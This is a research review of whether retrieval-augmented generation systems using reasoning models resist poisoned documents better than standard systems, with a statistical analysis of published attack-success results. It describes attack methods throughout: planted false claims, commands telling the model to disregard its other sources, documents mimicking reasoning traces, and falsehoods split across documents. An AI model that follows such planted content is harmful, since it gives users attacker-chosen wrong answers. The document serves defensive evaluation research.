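# Do retrieval systems built on reasoning models filter misinformation better than standard ones?

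## How poisoned retrieval works and how resistance to it is measured

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model reads relevant documents before answering a question. Without them, the model relies on what it learned in training, which has gaps and goes out of date. A RAG system searches a collection, such as Wikipedia, a company's files or the open web, and gives the model a few passages along with the question. This often makes the answers more accurate, but it also gives anyone who can edit a wiki page or publish a website some chance of influencing them.

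Several papers since 2025 claim that systems built on reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, filter false documents better than standard systems do. "Filtering" does not mean the same thing in all of these papers, and a single success rate can leave out most of what a model did with a false document.

### From question to answer

*RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline. An encoder converts each document in the collection into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. When a user asks a question, the encoder converts that too. A retriever compares the question's embedding with the documents' embeddings and returns the k closest documents, commonly five or ten. The system puts these documents and the question into one prompt, and the answering model writes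 a response using the documents and what it learned in training.

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened. The true year is 1932, but someone has added a page that gives 1951. The retriever ranks pages by their similarity to the question, so a false page about the bridge can rank as high as a true one. Unless the designer has added a separate screening step, the answering model has to do any filtering.

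Standard RAG retrieves documents once and then generates one answer with a model that has not been trained in extended reasoning. Developers typically train a reasoning model by rewarding correct results on problems with checkable answers, and the model learns to write a long reasoning trace before its answer. DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, is a well-known open example. *Chain-of-Thought Poisoning Attacks against R1-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 and describes what their traces usually contain. The model goes through the documents one at a time, listing candidate answers and the evidence for each. It then compares how well the pieces of evidence support one another and chooses an answer based on the evidence it treats as credible.

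This routine is the main reason to expect reasoning models to filter misinformation better. If a trace records 1932 from four pages and 1951 from one, later steps can use that conflict, but whether they do has to be tested.

The phrase "deep-reasoning RAG" covers two designs. In a single-pass design, a reasoning model takes over the last step of an otherwise unchanged pipeline. In a search loop, the model searches, reads, reasons and searches again. Li, Zhang and colleagues' survey, *Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning* (2025), makes a similar distinction between reasoning that improves individual stages of RAG and frameworks that interleave reasoning with search. In some loops, described in *Reasoning RAG via System 1 or System 2* (2025), the designer sets the rounds of refinement in advance. In agentic RAG, the model decides when to search, what to search for and when to stop. *A Survey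 of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes systems that get this behaviour from ordinary models through prompting alone.

A model in a single-pass pipeline can only weigh the retrieved documents against each other and its own memory, while a model in a loop can search for another source, though each extra search could also retrieve a poisoned page. An experiment that compares standard RAG with a reasoning model in a loop therefore changes both the model and the pipeline. *Architecture Matters* (Korn, 2026) avoids this by using the same reasoning model, GPT-5-mini, in both a single-pass pipeline and an agentic one.

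### Planted commands, planted false claims and ordinary errors

A poisoned document is one that somebody places in the collection to make the system give a chosen wrong answer. Some poisoned documents contain planted commands, which are instructions to the model about what to output. Others contain planted false claims, such as the wrong opening year for a bridge, written in the tone of an encyclopedia. The survey *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists hidden instructions, known in computer security as indirect prompt injection, separately from the poisoning of a collection with misleading passages.

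Filtering out commands and filtering out false claims require different abilities. A model can recognize a command by its form, since a reference text has no reason to give its reader orders, and can ignore it without any knowledge of the subject. A false claim can look like any other statement, so the model has to check it against the other documents or against memory. A model could therefore become much better at ignoring commands without getting any better at weighing claims, and an average over both kinds of attack would hide this.

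Collections also contain ordinary errors, such as outdated pages, misprints and honest mistakes, that nobody wrote to capture a particular question. These reach the model less reliably than an attacker's text does. When Korn added a plain false passage that was not tuned to the retriever, it appeared among the top ten documents for about 61.5% of questions, while a passage built for the attack appeared for nearly all of them. But ordinary errors can be numerous. Websites copy from one another, so pages with an old figure may outnumber those with the correction, and a test with one planted document does not reproduce this. Good results against poisoning are therefore only fairly indirect evidence of how well a system handles everyday misinformation.

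### The PoisonedRAG test

The standard test comes from *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024). They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three question sets and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each. They then planted five poisoned documents per question, all making false claims, in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. The retriever had to return each document, and the answering model had to give the wrong answer after reading it.

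The retriever returned five documents per question, and these were usually the five planted ones. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of questions for most combinations of model and document collection, and the lowest rate was 74%. Planted commands succeeded less often than false claims. With PaLM 2, the default model, they worked on 62% of items from Natural Questions (a set of real search queries), compared with 97% for false claims, partly because the retriever returned fewer of the commands.

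These figures are now mostly of historical interest. The models date from 2023 and earlier, and the test gives them little to weigh, because the documents are all false and agree with each other, so only the model's memory can contradict them. Korn objects that such a test shows whether a model follows a context that the attacker controls, but doesn't measure how well it reasons about conflicting evidence. In an appendix, Zou and colleagues also varied how many of the five documents in the prompt were poisoned, from one to five. The table gives the attack's success rate for each number, for an attacker with no access to the retriever.

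| Poisoned documents among five | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

Four true documents cut the attack's success rate roughly in half, even in a system with no reasoning training. Comparing a reasoning model's result on a one-document test with the well-known figure of 90% therefore credits the model with an effect caused by the test. Later work has moved towards the condition that is harder for the attacker. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one text per question, and Korn does the same with ten documents retrieved. This is closer to what an outsider could do in practice, and it gives the model true documents to compare with the false one.

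### Attack success rate and its two factors

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Song and colleagues write it as a product:

ASR = retrieval success × conditional success rate

Retrieval success is the share of questions for which the retriever returns the poisoned document. Among those questions, the conditional success rate is the share on which the system gives the attacker's answer.

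A hypothetical test of 200 questions shows why the split is useful. In system A, the retriever returns the poisoned document for 160 questions, and the model gives the attacker's answer on 40 of them, so the ASR is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. In system B, the retriever returns it for only 80, and the model again gives the attacker's answer on 40, so the ASR is 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. B's model accepts the false document twice as often when it is retrieved, but the two ASRs are equal because B's retriever returns it half as often. Claims about reasoning models concern the conditional rate, which is 25% for A and 50% for B.

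The product is exact only if the attacker's answer never appears without the poisoned document. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, searched the responses of Llama-3-8B, a small standard model, for the attacker's answer on 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several documents. They found it in 17 responses when the collection contained no poisoned document. Measuring a search loop also requires deciding what counts as retrieved, since the document may not turn up until a later search. Korn counts only the first search.

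Interpreting an attack's success rate also requires knowing clean accuracy, the system's accuracy when no poisoned document is present, because an attack cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one if the system already gets the question wrong. In the PoisonedRAG experiment on Natural Questions, the system answered 70% of the questions correctly without an attack, and the attack succeeded on 97%. At least 27 of the 97 successes per hundred questions must therefore have been on questions that the system would have missed anyway. Zou and colleagues did not adjust for this.

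Korn reports ASR over four sets of questions. When the single-pass system is attacked with the plain false passage, ASR is 32.8% over all questions, 52.1% over those where the retriever returned the poisoned document, 30.7% over those the system answers correctly without poisoning, and 49.3% over those that meet both conditions. The same experiment can therefore be reported as 31% or 52%. The 49.3% figure comes closest to measuring filtering, because it covers only cases where the system received the false document and would otherwise have answered correctly.

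### What a failed attack can mean

In system A, the model received the poisoned document 160 times and gave the attacker's answer 40 times. The ASR is the same whether, on the other 120 questions, the model correctly answered 1932, declined to answer, or gave some other wrong year.

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, show how much this can matter. They recorded abstentions, correct answers and attacker's answers separately over 432 configurations of a RAG system. Replacing Meta's Llama 4 Scout with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which is a reasoning model, raised ASR by 16.9 percentage points. It lowered correct answers by 8.8 points and abstentions by 8.0. So nearly half of Llama's apparent advantage in resisting the attack was a greater readiness to give no answer. (The two models differ in maker, size and training, so the comparison says little about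 reasoning as such.)

The measured success rate also depends on how a program recognises the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever that answer appeared anywhere in the response. This was fairly accurate for their responses, which the prompt had asked to be short. Checking by hand changed the success rate from 97% to 98% for PaLM 2 and from 97% to 92% for GPT-4. Text matching is less accurate on longer responses. With one poisoned passage per question on HotpotQA and no defence, Dahal and Xiong counted 60 successes in 100 by text matching, but only 35 when a second language model judged whether the response endorsed the attacker's answer. The judge was undecided on another nine.

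Text matching is a serious complication in testing reasoning models. It scores a response that gives 1932 and warns that one source gives 1951 as a successful attack, because the response contains "1951". Dahal and Xiong checked by hand 20 responses that a defence had apparently turned into successes for the attacker. In 14 of them, the model mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting the evidence for it. Model judges also make mistakes. The judge Dahal and Xiong used agreed with human labels on 64 of its 69 definite verdicts, but on only 64 of 95 cases if undecided ones count as disagreements.

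"Filtering", then, can refer to at least six behaviours, and an experiment can measure each of them separately:

- Detecting a conflict. The model says, in its trace or its answer, that a document is doubtful or contradicted.
- Rejecting a document, so that it has no influence on the final answer. The direct test is to remove the document and ask again. Dahal and Xiong found 46 HotpotQA questions on which one poisoned passage newly produced the attacker's answer, by text matching; on 45 of them the answer disappeared once they took the passage out.
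- Answering correctly while the poisoned document is in the prompt.
- Hedging, where the response offers both 1932 and 1951 and commits to neither.
- Abstaining.
- Keeping true documents. A system that distrusts everything will resist poison and be of little use.

Detection needs to be distinguished from influence, because a model can flag a poisoned document and still follow it, or answer correctly without flagging it. Korn's seven response categories combine correctness with detection, hedging and failure to answer. The harm that defences do to answers when no document is poisoned gets less attention. On 200 clean items from Natural Questions, Dahal and Xiong's judge marked 92 of the undefended system's answers as correct; with one defence, 17 of those 92 were marked wrong. Dahal and Xiong treat these correctness labels as preliminary, because the judge agreed with humans less on correctness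 than on endorsement.

### A reference point from standard models

*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) provides a recent baseline for two models without reasoning training, GPT-4o and the much smaller LLaMA-3.1-8B. Each model first answered 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, without any documents. GPT-4o got 74 right and LLaMA 49. The models then answered again with three passages placed directly in the prompt, so retrieval success did not affect the results. None, one, two or all of the passages were false, and the models were instructed to choose the most reliable information if the passages conflicted. The table shows the share of previously correct answers that each model lost.

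| Passages in the prompt | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three true | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| One false, two true | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| Two false, one true | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Surprisingly, the first row shows that both models lost more than a third of their correct answers with no false passage present, so the bottom row greatly overstates the effect of misinformation. Compared with the clean condition, GPT-4o lost 19 more points with three false passages and 4 more with one false passage among three. The 4-point difference is three questions out of 74. The LLaMA figures do not rise steadily, but the dip in the last row amounts to a single question. These figures fit a base of 48 questions better than the stated 49.

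Yigit-Sert suggests that the clean passages, which a program selected, were sometimes incomplete. The study's confidence ratings are consistent with this. Yigit-Sert scored the wording of each wrong answer from 0 (hedged) to 2 (assertive), and for both models the average was about 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three true ones. The average for errors with true passages was therefore about 0.4 or below. So when the models lost correct answers after clean retrieval, most of their responses were probably hedges or failures to commit, whereas the false passages led them to state wrong answers firmly.

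## Three answers to the question

In Yigit-Sert's test, two standard models gave firm but wrong answers after reading false passages. Researchers disagree about whether a model that reasons first would do better, and their answers fall into three groups. Some hold that reasoning filters out false documents. Others hold that it filters unreliably and gives attackers something new to exploit. A third group thinks it matters more how the system gathers documents and which component reads them.

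### Reasoning filters out false documents

The argument that reasoning models filter misinformation better rests on a routine that Song and colleagues found in reasoning traces after a single retrieval. The model lists candidate answers with their evidence, compares the evidence, and answers from whatever seems credible. For the bridge that opened in 1932, the model can compare the planted year, 1951, with the other four retrieved pages and with what it learned in training, then reject it. A standard model has the same five pages in its prompt but has to resolve the conflict without writing out these steps.

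The argument also depends on what poisoned documents are like. According to Song and colleagues, planted commands are openly malicious, so a reasoning model can easily spot them, while planted false claims usually assert the wrong answer without a complete chain of evidence and so lose the comparison in the second step. If real attacks have these defects, and if the model's answer depends on the steps it writes, then a reasoning model should make a retrieval system safer. *Too Fast to Doubt?* (2026) supports the same conclusion by arguing that models that skip reasoning and return a decision directly are vulnerable to planted conclusions and planted evidence. If the argument holds, designers should let only models capable of deliberate reasoning read untrusted documents.

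How far can one rely on the three steps? Song and colleagues describe the usual format of a trace, and a trace can have this format without doing the work. The abridged example they print, about a television cook's brother, contains no rival answer for the model to reject. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) treats a similar routine as something developers have to teach. Its models learn to write out what each document says, how the documents relate, and whether what remains is enough to answer. This training roughly doubled their score for correctly refusing when the documents could not support an answer, whereas the behaviour of untuned models varied widely with the wording of the prompt. (Refusing for lack of evidence is a different skill from rejecting a planted claim, so the result bears on poisoning only indirectly.)

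The third step is the most doubtful, because the model has to know which evidence is credible. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), models revised their answers more when a claim came from a popular source, but not when it came from a more reliable one. Deliberation helped somewhat. Prompting the models to assess reliability first made them better at distinguishing sources, and asking for step-by-step reasoning improved two measures related to truth. The test used only numerical questions, with altered figures that the researchers assigned to sources, so it may not reflect how models treat real-world misinformation.

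### Reasoning can build on a false document

In *Thinking in a Crowd*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ask whether reasoning helps a model reject bad information or leads it to rationalise a flawed premise. They worry about the second possibility because careful reasoning from true premises leads to a true conclusion, but it can't make a false premise true. If the model accepts a false document early on, better reasoning may only help it argue more convincingly for the wrong answer.

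One of their test items shows how this could happen. The question is which figure of speech, apostrophe or paradox, appears in a remark that nobody goes to Rebecca's Bistro anymore because it's too crowded. The correct answer is paradox, but a misleading snippet defines "apostrophe" as the punctuation mark. A model that accepts this definition can find the mark in "Rebecca's" and choose the wrong option on what looks like solid textual evidence. The definition is correct for the other meaning of the word, so a check for false statements might not catch it.

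Zhao and colleagues conclude that models need to be able to evaluate information as well as think. Their evidence for rationalisation is weaker. With reasoning switched on, responses were longest when the snippets were misleading, and they suggest the models may have been trying to reconcile conflicting cues. But a model that was checking the snippet and rejecting it would also write more. Their classification of reasoning errors doesn't show which explanation is right, because it comes from questions asked without a snippet.

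Another possibility is that reasoning neither causes nor cures the weakness. *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026) summarises earlier work in which injected false premises reduced accuracy even on questions the model could otherwise answer correctly. Reasoning training did not remove the weakness, which the earlier work traced to instruction tuning, the stage at which developers train a model to follow the instructions in its prompt.

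*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and Chen, 2026) makes the stronger claim that better reasoning increases vulnerability. Its attack spreads a falsehood over several documents, so that the model deduces it only by reading them together. This gets around the three-step routine described at the start, because no single document contains a complete false answer to list and check. A model too weak to combine the documents would never reach the falsehood. The mechanism is plausible, but the three language models tested probably differ in more than reasoning ability, so comparing them can't show that reasoning is responsible.

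Song and colleagues, who also belong under this answer, hypothesize that a model may mistake a document written in the style of a reasoning trace for its own earlier reasoning and continue from it. Attackers can imitate this style because it is fairly fixed. If the hypothesis is right, reasoning training creates this weakness. However, such a document also contains a connected argument for the false answer, which Song and colleagues say ordinary poisoned documents lack. It could therefore win the comparison in the second step even if the model doesn't mistake it for its own reasoning. A high success rate for the attack is compatible with either explanation.

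Finally, an attacker may want to waste computation rather than change the answer. *CODE* (2026) describes planted documents whose contradictions make a reasoning model think for longer than it needs to. The model could still answer correctly, and the attack success rate would then be zero even though the operator paid for the extra computation.

### The design of the system matters more than the model

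Besides the single-pass and agentic pipelines, Korn ran GPT-5-mini in two other designs. In one, separate copies of the model each read one document and then debate. The other is a recursive language model, which writes code to inspect and compare a large body of text and calls itself on parts of it. Three of the four systems were about equally accurate on clean documents (the debate system did much worse), yet the same attack fooled them at very different rates. Korn therefore calls architecture a "first-order variable". If the same model can resist a poisoned document in one pipeline and accept it in another, we can't infer much about a system's safety from its use of a reasoning model.

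Korn held the model constant, so the experiment doesn't show that design matters more than the model. When Pereira and colleagues swapped models, the attack success rate changed considerably.

It is also unclear which part of the recursive system's design made it the most resistant. Korn offers two explanations without separating them. One is evidence dilution, since the poisoned document was among roughly 2,600 passages instead of ten. The other is that the system cross-checked passages systematically. The difference matters in practice because an attacker could presumably undo dilution by planting more pages. Cross-checking, on the other hand, is close to the second step in Song and colleagues' account, except that the system is designed to allow it.

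In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the model that writes the answer from reading retrieved documents at all, because detecting misinformation doesn't guarantee a safe answer.

Yu and colleagues give a supporting argument, which they present as informal, based on attention, the operation by which a language model combines information from different parts of its input. At each position in the text, attention takes a weighted average of information from earlier positions. To judge whether a passage is suspicious, the model has to give it some weight, which mixes the passage's content into the same internal state the model uses to write its answer. An instruction to ignore the passage may reduce that weight but can't guarantee that it falls to zero.

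This proves less than it might seem to, because a poisoned page also affects the internal state of a model that reads it and replies that the page is wrong. That influence is harmless and often useful, so a model can answer safely without giving the page a weight of zero. Isolation also doesn't remove the false claim. In Yu and colleagues' system, one component reduces the documents to short factual claims, and another checks whether other sources support them. This removes the poisoned page's wording, but the system still has to decide whether the page's claim is true, and several planted pages that agree with one another can mislead that check.

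### Where the positions fit together

Much of the disagreement arises because the answers consider different attacks. Song and colleagues argue that reasoning models resist older attacks and that new attacks can exploit their reasoning, and both claims can be true. The first might matter most to a buyer choosing between two systems today, and the second to someone defending a system against a determined attacker.

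Zhao and colleagues' result also conflicts less with the case for filtering than their wording suggests. Their claim that thinking amplifies the damage is about how far accuracy falls from its level without any snippet. The thinking mode starts at a higher accuracy, so it can fall further and still be more accurate, as it was in nearly all of their misleading conditions.

Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning is the weakness, and they propose a defence that isolates documents from one another, a design close to that of Yu and colleagues. But isolation also prevents the model from combining documents for legitimate purposes, as many questions require.

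The practical recommendations appear to conflict. If reasoning reliably filters out misinformation, the best protection is a strong reasoning model that reads everything and writes the answer. Yu and colleagues would not let even that model read the raw documents if it also wrote the answer. A designer could partly satisfy both recommendations by using a reasoning model to check extracted claims and a separate model to write the answer. Those who emphasize system design are also split, since Korn's most resistant system had access to far more raw text than the others, while Yu and colleagues want the answering model to have none.

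### The points that divide them

Six empirical questions separate these positions.

- Do known attacks fail more often against reasoning models? If the three steps work as described, both planted commands and planted false claims should succeed less often. An improvement on commands alone would not be enough.

- Is reasoning the cause of any gain? Reasoning models often differ from standard ones in age, size and other training. The most direct test uses the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

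- Does detection govern the answer? The case for filtering assumes that a model won't rely on a document it doubts. *Beyond Belief* (2026) gives some reason to question this. Four open-weight models that could use tools carried out nearly all the requests in false logistics notices, and how credible they found a notice did not significantly predict whether they acted on it. Carrying out a request is different from asserting a fact, so the gap may be smaller in question answering. People show a related effect, as *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* points out: misinformation continues to shape their inferences after they have explicitly accepted a correction.

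- Do the gains survive attacks aimed at the reasoning itself? Attacks designed for standard models give reasoning models a fairly easy test. Song and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both expect the advantage to shrink or reverse once the attacker plans for a model that reasons.

- Does repeated search help? Korn thinks a search loop can work as a kind of implicit majority vote across sources. But when the loop gave wrong answers, it repeated the attacker's wording more often than the single-pass system did.

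- Do the results carry over to long research tasks? Song and colleagues and Korn used short questions with definite answers, for which a collection such as Wikipedia often holds several relevant passages. A research report contains many claims, and some may have only one source. For those, comparing documents can't expose an error, and a mistake accepted early may shape what the system searches for next.

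## Do known attacks fail more often against reasoning models?

The main experimental support for the claim comes from Song and colleagues, who in May 2025 ran older attacks against a standard model and a reasoning model. One kind of planted command succeeded half as often against the reasoning model. Planted false claims also succeeded less often, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

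### The comparison

Song and colleagues chose 100 questions with definite answers from MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing queries and about 8.8 million web passages. Both of their systems used the same retriever and short prompt, searched once, and retrieved five passages. One system answered with Qwen2.5-7B, a standard model from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters. The other used a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

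They tried five kinds of poisoned document on each system:

- a single sentence stating the wrong answer;
- a simple command to output the wrong answer;
- a hijacking command, which also tells the model to disregard everything else it has retrieved;
- a false claim in the style of PoisonedRAG, where a language model writes a passage supporting the wrong answer;
- their own design, which argues for the wrong answer in the style of a reasoning trace.

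The table gives the ASR for each.

| Poisoned document | Retrieved | ASR, standard model | ASR, reasoning model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single false sentence | 99% | 32% | 24% | −8 |
| Simple command | 99% | 34% | 25% | −9 |
| Hijacking command | 95% | 65% | 32% | −33 |
| PoisonedRAG false claim | 99% | 58% | 51% | −7 |
| Reasoning-style document | 89% | 56% | 61% | +5 |

The two systems share a retriever, so each kind of document reached both models equally often, and the differences come entirely from how the models answered. The conditional success rate fell from 68.4% to 33.7% for hijacking and from 58.6% to 51.5% for PoisonedRAG's false claims.

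Song and colleagues leave it slightly unclear how many poisoned documents the models saw. They define the attack as adding one document per question, but they also generated documents in five rounds to make retrieval more likely, and they don't say whether all five went into the collection. If only one did, the model had four other passages to compare it with.

The hijacking attack adds to the simple command an instruction to disregard the other passages. This addition raised the success rate from 34% to 65% against the standard model, but only from 25% to 32% against the reasoning model, so the reasoning model mostly ignored it. The 32% rate is not much higher than the rate for a single false sentence. Song and colleagues say that the reasoning model detects the hijacking, but they measured success rates, not how often the model called a document suspicious.

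They also asked three annotators to rate the system's reasoning in ten successful attacks of each of three kinds. The annotators found it credible in 80% of cases for PoisonedRAG's false claims and 13% for hijacking commands. A user who reads the reasoning would therefore have a fair chance of noticing a successful hijack, but a much smaller chance of noticing that the system had accepted a false claim.

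### Which differences could be chance

A different set of 100 questions would have given somewhat different success rates. If the two systems' results count as independent samples, the 95% margin of error for the difference between success rates p₁ and p₂ is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/100 + p₂(1 − p₂)/100].

The hijacking rate falls from 0.65 to 0.32, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true fall is probably between 20 and 46 points, clearly more than chance. For PoisonedRAG's false claims, the margin is about 14 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 21 points to a rise of 7. The 5-point rise for the reasoning-style document is also within its margin of error, 14 points. Neither of the two simplest attacks shows a clear fall (8 ± 12 points for the false sentence and 9 ± 13 for the simple command).

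Pooling the results for the two kinds of false claim doesn't settle whether they fail more often against the reasoning model. They succeeded in 90 of 200 attempts against the standard model and 75 of 200 against the reasoning model, a drop of 7.5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 10 points. The real margin is probably wider because both kinds of claim were tested on the same questions. Song and colleagues would have needed nearly 400 questions to reduce the margin for PoisonedRAG's false claims to 7 points.

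The clear result for hijacking and the unclear one for false claims are unlikely to reflect the same underlying effect. The fall for hijacking was 26 points larger than the fall for PoisonedRAG's false claims, and the margin of error on that difference is about 19 points.

A paired test would be better than these calculations because both systems answered the same questions. Some questions are probably easy to attack whichever model answers, which adds noise when only totals are compared. McNemar's test, the usual choice for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the questions on which the two systems' outcomes differ. Suppose PoisonedRAG's false claim fooled only the standard model on 8 questions and only the reasoning model on 1. The difference would be 7 points, with a p-value (how often chance alone would produce a gap at least this large) of about 0.04. If the counts were 30 and 23, the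 difference would still be 7 points, but the p-value would be about 0.4. The test can't be run here because Song and colleagues report only totals, not each system's result on each question. The missing data don't change the conclusion about hijacking, where the p-value would be about 0.001 even with the least favourable pairing that fits the totals.

Dahal and Xiong saved their answers question by question, which allowed a more precise comparison. On 100 HotpotQA questions, adding a warning about unreliable evidence to the prompt raised the number of responses containing the attacker's answer from 60 to 72. If those were independent samples, the 12-point rise would have a margin of error of 13 points and could be due to chance. Their paired analysis, which compares the two responses to each question, gives an interval of 4 to 21 points, which excludes zero.

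Few papers on attacks treat small differences this carefully. *ToxicRAG* (2026) reports that its attack beats the best earlier ones by 0 to 11 points, but states that it does not claim statistical significance because each figure comes from a single run.

The clear gain in Song and colleagues' experiment is against a planted command that tells the model to disregard its other sources. That protection is useful, but it differs from filtering misinformation because a model can recognise a command by its form alone. Reasoning may still help with false claims, since the data are consistent with a benefit of 10 or even 20 points.

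### What else differs between the two models

Even the clear result may not be due to reasoning, because the two models also differ in their earlier training. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, reports that the reasoning model was built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba specialised for mathematics. Song and colleagues compared the reasoning model with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

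This could affect the results in either direction. A model specialised for mathematics may remember fewer facts about history or geography, which would make it less able to recognise a false claim. *ADMIT* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study of poisoned fact-checking, shows how much memory can matter. Its attack succeeded on 52% of claims where the model's own knowledge, the retrieved evidence and the truth all agreed, and on 98% of claims that neither the model nor the evidence could settle. If the reasoning model knew less than the standard one, Song and colleagues' test would understate the benefit of reasoning against false claims.

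The difference in training could also make the reasoning model look better than it is at resisting commands. A model that is bad at following instructions will also fail to follow an attacker's, even if it doesn't detect anything suspicious. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, found with their much larger models that a model can reason well but follow instructions poorly. An early version trained only by reinforcement learning scored 95.9% on a mathematics test but 46.6% on a test of following instructions. The finished DeepSeek-R1 scored 97.3% and 83.3%. Song and colleagues did not test how well their two models follow legitimate instructions, so a poorer ability to follow instructions could explain the fall in hijacking.

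The reasoning model also learned to reason by a different method from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek trained R1 largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. It then produced the smaller models by distillation, training them on text that R1 had written. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) treats the distilled 7B model as a product of supervised training and uses it as a starting point for reinforcement learning. A distilled model may copy the form of R1's traces without matching R1's ability to judge which source is right. Results from such a small distilled model may not hold for the much larger reasoning models of late 2026.

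Song and colleagues say that RAG systems normally answer their 100 questions correctly, but they don't report either model's accuracy without an attack. They also don't say how they decided whether an attack succeeded. If they used text matching on the whole output, including the reasoning trace, the reasoning model would seem more vulnerable than it is.

Without clean accuracy figures, we also can't rule out that ASR fell partly because the model was less capable. This probably explains little of the hijacking result, though. A model that often failed to answer would have lowered every attack's success rate by a similar proportion, but the rate fell by half for hijacking and by about an eighth for PoisonedRAG's false claims.

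Song and colleagues also compared distilled reasoning models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Every attack succeeded less often against larger models, and their own reasoning-style document remained the most successful at each size. This fits the idea that more capable models filter better, but the comparison has a similar flaw, because the two smaller models started from mathematical versions of Qwen and the largest from a general one, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*. Song and colleagues also tested no standard models at 1.5 or 32 billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether the advantage of reasoning grows with size. The trend may not hold for other attacks, since Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more susceptible to InceptionRAG, which spreads a falsehood over several documents.

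### Do other benchmarks agree?

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test of known attacks. It tests 13 attacks on five question sets and on expanded versions of each. Seven of the attacks are designed to produce a chosen wrong answer, and the other six are designed to make the system refuse to answer. The standard setup retrieved five texts once and answered with GPT-4o-mini, and each result was an average of five runs.

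Zhang, Xin and colleagues also tested ten answering models on Natural Questions, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ. All ten were substantially vulnerable. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the most resistant, especially to attacks designed to produce a specific wrong answer. It can answer with or without extended reasoning, and they don't mention turning extended reasoning on. If reasoning training were the main source of protection, we would expect DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ to be unusually resistant too. Something else in how developers train their models seems to matter at least as much.

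The benchmark also shows that attack success rates depend heavily on the documents in the collection. For each question, Zhang, Xin and colleagues added either 5 or 30 texts supporting the correct answer to the expanded collections. The table shows the success rates on MS MARCO, with GPT-4o-mini as the answering model in every case.

| Attack | Original collection | 5 true texts added | 30 true texts added |
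|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG false claims | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| Commands tuned to the retriever | 93% | 32% | 7% |
| CorruptRAG, false claims written as updates | 96% | 66% | 44% |

Much of this drop, from 81% to 8%, happened in retrieval. Judging by the benchmark's retrieval scores, PoisonedRAG's texts filled about 4.7 of the five places in the prompt with the original collection and 1.4 with the largest. But the drop is about ten times the one Song and colleagues saw for the same type of attack when they changed the model. The texts added to enlarge the collection were unusually helpful, since GPT-4o-mini wrote them to support the right answer and each began with the exact question. A real collection would rarely contain 30 such pages on an obscure fact.

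An attack's success also depends on which model writes the poisoned documents. On Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 62% of the time when GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts and 84% of the time when GPT-4.1 wrote them. With GPT-4.1's texts, the success rate varied only between 81% and 84% across the four OpenAI models tested as answerers. The same named attack can therefore vary in difficulty between papers, so a reasoning model's result in one paper can't safely be compared with a standard model's result in another.

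Wu and colleagues make a more direct comparison by grouping their results into open-weight standard models, commercial standard models and reasoning models. In their test, a system retrieves passages about a claim and decides whether the claim is supported or refuted. They used 100 claims from each of four sets, covering general knowledge, health, science and climate. An attack succeeds only if it reverses the verdict, so a reply of "not enough information" counts as a failed attack.

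Their own averages don't support their conclusion that reasoning models are more vulnerable than other families. When the retrieved passages included strong evidence against the attack, it succeeded on 80% of claims with open-weight models, 67% with reasoning models and 65% with commercial ones. With one poisoned passage among five, averaging their per-model results gives success rates of 50%, 48% and 37% for the same three groups. Reasoning models resisted the attack about as well as open-weight standard models, or somewhat better, but less well than commercial ones.

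The most closely matched models in their data are Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ, a reasoning model of the same size from the same developer. The table gives attack success rates with one poisoned passage per claim.

| Claims | Qwen2.5-32B, five passages | QwQ, five passages | Qwen2.5-32B, ten passages | QwQ, ten passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 52% | 53% | 69% | 66% |
| Health | 33% | 45% | 38% | 54% |
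| Science | 54% | 40% | 66% | 41% |
| Climate | 47% | 67% | 63% | 63% |

The reasoning model, QwQ, was better on science and worse on health, and with ten passages both differences exceed the margin of error of about 13 points. Over all four sets, the two models were nearly equal, averaging 47% and 51% with five passages and 59% and 56% with ten. This is hard to reconcile with a general ability to filter false claims. QwQ had a clearer advantage when half of the ten passages were poisoned (78% against 87%), mostly because of the science claims.

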